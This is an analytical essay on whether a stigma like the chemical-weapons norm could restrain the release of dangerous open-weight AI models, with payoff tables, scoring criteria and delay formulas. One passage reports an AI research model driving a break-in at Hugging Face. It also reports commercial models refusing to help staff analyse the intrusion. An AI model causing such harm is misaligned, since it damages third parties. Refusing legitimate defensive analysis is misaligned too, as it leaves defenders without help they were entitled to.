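### The three explanations with a developer as the actor

The inequality for gas applies to dangerous models with little change. A developer publishes a model if b − r − s − a > 0, where b is now the gain from publishing over the best alternative, such as selling access, r is the harm that returns to the developer in kind, s is punishment by customers, courts and governments, and a is the developer's own reluctance.

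Commey uses a more compact version, in which the developer ranks its choices by π − χJ, where π is its profit, J is the expected harm to others, and χ is the share of that harm the developer counts against its profit. Fear of punishment and aversion both raise χ.

If deterrence prevented gas attacks, the chemical record offers little help in building a norm against releasing dangerous models. A government that used gas first could expect its own troops to be gassed. A developer that publishes a dangerous model can expect a rival to publish one too, which may lose it some customers but does further harm to the public. Governments might retaliate against a release, but so far the talk has been of retaliation against restrictions. Brookings, for instance, warned in August 2026 that American bans on Chinese open models would invite retaliation. A small part of the deterrent remains, because criminals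 can use a published model against the developer's own country. Amodei thinks China might cooperate against AI-assisted biological weapons because that is in its own interest.

Scharre and Lamberth believe that fear of reprisal, rather than international condemnation, restrains armies during war. If so, a norm against releasing dangerous models would lack the chemical norm's main support. But the record is mixed, since Roosevelt's pledge still constrained American planners after Germany's surrender, when the danger of reprisal was much smaller.

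If states refrained from using gas because it was of little use to them, developers will refrain from releasing dangerous models only while publishing brings them little profit or prestige. At present it brings plenty. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes the Chinese strategy as giving the weights away, selling the services around them and owning the dependency that results. Commey adds that a company may publish to undercut a competitor's paid product or to set a technical standard, while other people suffer the harm from misuse. These gains change with the market, so Alibaba, which kept Qwen4-Max private mainly for commercial reasons, could publish its next model for commercial reasons too.

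The low-utility explanation can still help in designing a norm against dangerous releases. Armies could give up gas partly because explosives served the same purpose. Developers will give up dangerous releases more readily if they can get most of the benefit another way. For instance, publishing a version without the dangerous capabilities, or giving vetted researchers and hospitals a private copy, would lower b without shaming anybody.

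Of the explanations for chemical restraint, stigma is the most useful to people who want a norm against releasing dangerous models, because they could try to create a similar stigma. How strong it would need to be depends on the developer's alternatives to release.

### One developer's choice

Suppose a company has trained a model that is nearly as good at hacking as the best in the world. It can sell access and keep the weights, publish a version trained without the hacking material, or publish the full model. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars. The last two columns give π − χJ, where χ is the share of the harm J that the company counts as its own cost, first for a share of 2% and then for 20%.

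| Choice | Profit (π) | Expected harm to others (J) | Value if χ = 2% | Value if χ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No rival has published a similar model* | | | | |
| Keep the weights private | 100 | 20 | 99.6 | 96 |
| Publish without the hacking material | 122 | 80 | 120.4 | 106 |
| Publish in full | 130 | 320 | 123.6 | 66 |
| *A rival has published a similar model* | | | | |
| Keep the weights private | 70 | 20 | 69.6 | 66 |
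| Publish without the hacking material | 105 | 30 | 104.4 | 99 |
| Publish in full | 115 | 50 | 114 | 105 |

With weak stigma and no rival, the company publishes in full. It gains 30 over keeping the weights private, and the extra harm of 300 lowers its payoff by only 6. When χ is 20%, it publishes the safer version. The safer version beats the full one once χ passes about 3%, but keeping the weights private beats the safer version only above about 37%. Mild disapproval can thus change what a company publishes, but stopping it from publishing at all would take much more. Moonshot's handling of Kimi K3.1 Pro fits this pattern.

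The lower half of the table is less encouraging. Once a rival has published a similar model, the company's paying customers have a free alternative and releasing its own model adds little harm, so even the company with stronger scruples publishes in full.

The calculation also assumes that punishment grows with harm, but a company can lose no more than everything it owns. If it helped cause a pandemic, courts could make it pay for only a small fraction of the damage. Restraint in releasing a model that dangerous therefore has to come from the developer's own aversion to releasing it or from a rule that applies before publication.

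### What a stigma would need

#### A plain line

A norm of "no open weights" would be as clear as "no gas", but it would rule out thousands of harmless and useful models, and almost nobody wants it. A norm of "no dangerous weights" is more like Schelling's "some gas", because it doesn't settle how dangerous a model must be or who decides.

Scharre and Lamberth describe a way round this. The treaties on land mines and cluster munitions ban the weapons outright and put the complicated exceptions in the definitions, which few people read. A ban on releasing dangerous weights could likewise have a simple headline and a technical annex. Scharre and Lamberth also advise framing early bans around a weapon's intended effect, as states did with lasers meant to blind people permanently. That advice does not transfer to model releases, because developers nearly always publish with lawful intentions.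 For the same reason, almost every developer would comply with the general purpose criterion, and only the person who misuses the model would violate it.

A new norm can also build on an older stigma. Scharre and Lamberth think that the bans on gas drew on ancient prohibitions of poison, and that the ban on land mines made the later ban on cluster munitions easier. By that reasoning, a norm against publishing models that can guide a beginner to a biological or chemical weapon has a better chance than a limit on hacking skills, because most people already regard such weapons with horror and governments have already banned them. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have also promised not to help anyone make chemical weapons. A government might argue that this promise obliges it to stop the release of a model that could provide such help on its territory, but that argument is untested.

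#### Visible breaches

A norm against releasing dangerous models would be easier to monitor than the norm against chemical attack, because publishing weights is a public act, whereas a government can hide or deny a gas attack. Outsiders can also test a published model within weeks, as they did with GLM-5.3. But their findings usually come after the weights have spread, so shaming the developer can affect only its next release.

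A norm against releasing dangerous models would also not cover unreleased ones. Amodei suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that a laboratory trains in secret and gives only to an army and a security service.

#### Someone to condemn them

United Nations experts and the OPCW could publicly defend the norm against gas, and they could point to the deaths at Halabja and Ghouta. Open weights have caused no comparable disaster, and no international body has the job of judging a release. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes it as a channel for safety. Governments could eventually use it to complain about a release, but both have strong reasons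 to defend their own companies.

Governments can also restrict models without condemning their release. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, wrote that both governments were signalling in July 2026 that they would rein in open models. He thought Washington's aim was to protect investment in American models, and a measure taken for that reason does not lead anyone to see dangerous releases as shameful.

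AI companies currently write their own rules on weapons. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* (Sofi, 2026) opens with an Anthropic job advertisement for a policy manager for chemical weapons and explosives. Sofi sees it as a sign that the industry is building private controls outside the treaties that already cover such weapons. A company can enforce such rules on models it hosts, but it has no standing to condemn a competitor.

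Law might not prevent the release of dangerous models in the United States, because the constitution protects speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system from the start. A stigma against release does not depend on how the courts rule, since customers and engineers may shun a developer either way.

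### Scoring the two cases

Three of the criteria below come from Scharre and Lamberth's idea of feasibility, and the cost of abstaining corresponds to their idea of military value. The need for an institution comes from Wasil and colleagues. A score of 2 means the condition favours a norm, 1 means it is mixed, and 0 means it works against one. The 1925 column shows the norm against gas when it was young.

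| Criterion | Gas in 1925 | Gas today | Publishing dangerous weights today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the line | 2: "no gas" | 2: the same, with disputes about tear gas | 0: needs an agreed measure of danger |
| Visibility of breaches | 1: victims can report attacks, governments can deny them | 1: laboratories can confirm an agent if inspectors get samples | 2: publication is public and outsiders can test the file |
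| Number of capable actors | 1: the main industrial powers | 0: dozens of countries with chemical plants | 1: few at the frontier, many more a year or two later |
| Cost of abstaining | 1: armies were unsure what gas was worth | 2: strong armies have better weapons | 0: open developers lose customers and users lose adaptable models |
| Standing institution | 0: no inspectors | 2: the OPCW, though short of money | 1: national testers and EU enforcement, but no international body |
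| Total out of 10 | 5 | 7 | 4 |

Model weights score only slightly worse than gas did in 1925. The lack of an institution does not rule out a norm against releasing dangerous models, since the OPCW came 72 years after the Geneva Protocol. A large number of capable actors does not rule one out either, because restraint from gas has lasted while chemical industries spread across the world.

The low scores on clarity and cost are more serious, and they are connected. A rule against releasing any model before independent testers have examined it would be easy to state and check, and it would cost developers far less than a ban. With 2 for clarity and 1 for cost, the total would rise to 7, the same as for gas today. But the score would improve partly because the rule requires less, since a developer could pay for the tests, publish alarming results and release the model anyway.

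### Whose norm it would be

If American companies with closed models promoted a norm against releasing dangerous models, many people would see it as domination, as several Arab governments saw the chemical ban. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei concedes that a ban on American businesses using Chinese open models would shield American AI companies from competition, though he says that was never his aim. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes him as balancing opposition to bans with support for tougher controls on the most powerful systems.

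Commey's economic model supports the suspicion. It implies that a company that profits from restricted access, and bears none of the loss to people it shuts out, may want more restriction than is good for society. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restriction would deepen poorer countries' dependence on foreign suppliers. Anthropic's customers abroad experienced the effects of such dependence in June, when they lost access to two models at once because of a decision in Washington.

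The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 also supports the objectors. OpenAI's own investigation identified one of its internal research models, run with reduced safeguards, as the main driver. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, commercial models refused to help, apparently because the evidence looked like an attack. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open model that they ran on their own machines. A single case can't show how often closed developers' models cause such damage or how often open models help to repair it.

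A norm against releasing dangerous models would have to begin with equal treatment. The Chemical Weapons Convention imposes the same duties on every member, which is one reason most of the Arab states that first refused to sign eventually joined. An equivalent rule for AI would require closed models, including those that companies use only internally, to be tested as strictly as open ones. The governments and companies that gained from the rule would also have to give something up. The OPCW supports peaceful chemistry, and a similar commitment for AI might be a guarantee that hospitals, universities and network defenders abroad will not suddenly lose access to hosted models. That would be hard to arrange because it would bind the US government as well as the companies.

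The objection also assumes that open weights make their users independent. Sharma doubts this, because Chinese companies profit from the dependence that free models create. Some of the restraint so far has also come from Chinese developers. A rule that was based on what Moonshot and Z.ai have already done, and that Beijing helped write, would be much harder to dismiss as American domination.

Self-interested advocates can change their claims, as the US Chemical Warfare Service did in the 1920s. Companies that sell closed models may be right to warn about open weights, but a norm will last longer if people with no financial stake can confirm their warnings.

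### When one developer breaks ranks

The norm against chemical weapons has survived several violators, and Syria's use of gas did not give gas to anyone else. Publishing a dangerous model even once makes it permanently available to everyone, so a norm against release has to hold among nearly all capable developers. After one developer publishes, the others lose their reason to hold back, as the lower half of the hypothetical table shows.

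Withholding dangerous models is usually defended as a way to buy time, which is reasonable because the choice arises again with each new generation, but the delay may favor well-resourced attackers over ordinary defenders. In Commey's illustrative baseline, well-resourced attackers who cannot download a model take about 1.05 years on average to get an adequate substitute through theft, foreign releases or their own work, while ordinary defenders take about 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of those attackers would have an equivalent, compared with 50% of the defenders. Publishing at the start would therefore raise access at one year by 50 percentage points for defenders and 39 for well-resourced attackers. It would raise access most for opportunistic attackers, who have no other route to the model. Commey stresses that nobody has measured these rates. When he varied 13 inputs, each of his four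 policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, came out best under some assumptions.

Giving trusted defenders the model early could improve the bargain. Using Commey's assumptions, the chance that a defender has protection running before attackers find a substitute and before the public release is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the defender's speed, λ is the attackers' speed and τ is the length of the head start in years. Suppose defenders need six months on average, so μ = 2, and attackers move at the baseline rate of 0.95. A head start of six months then succeeds 52% of the time. A head start of two weeks, the length of Z.ai's delay, succeeds 7% of the time.

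Delaying a model's release helps most against hacking, because defenders can use the time to patch software. Amodei expects biology to be different, because a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. If he is right, a few months of restraint would achieve little, so a norm would need almost complete compliance for the models where failure would be worst. Hardware requirements are still an obstacle, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3. But a well-funded group could rent the machines, and smaller derivatives of large models often follow.

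These difficulties make the number of frontier developers especially important. A few companies in two countries can watch one another and talk. If they wait to establish a norm until dozens of developers can train a dangerous model, it will need more agreement than the norm against gas ever achieved.

### A threshold that moves

Sulfur mustard is as harmful now as in 1917, but a model that seems alarming this year may be ordinary next year, once other models have caught up and defenders have adapted. Commey notes that two equally capable models may deserve different treatment if attackers already have a substitute for one of them. A threshold based on a fixed score or amount of computing would soon cover harmless models or miss dangerous ones.

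Chemical arms control has dealt with a milder version of this problem. The general purpose criterion covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, and in 2019 members added the Novichok nerve agents to the schedules after the Salisbury attack. The equivalent for AI would define danger by effect, for example as enabling people without expertise to do serious harm that they could not do with existing tools. Specialists could then revise the tests without changing the rule. They would need to be able to do this by majority vote, because Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has obstructed updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of arms and technology exporters that decides by consensus.

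The testers would also have to fix the baseline for a set period, so that a developer could not excuse its model by pointing to one a competitor published the month before.

A changing threshold also makes stigma harder to build. People condemn gas because they think it is always wrong, whereas the case against many model releases is that they come too soon, which is less likely to seem disgraceful. Models that help beginners make biological weapons may be an exception, since people could condemn one without first asking what other models can do.
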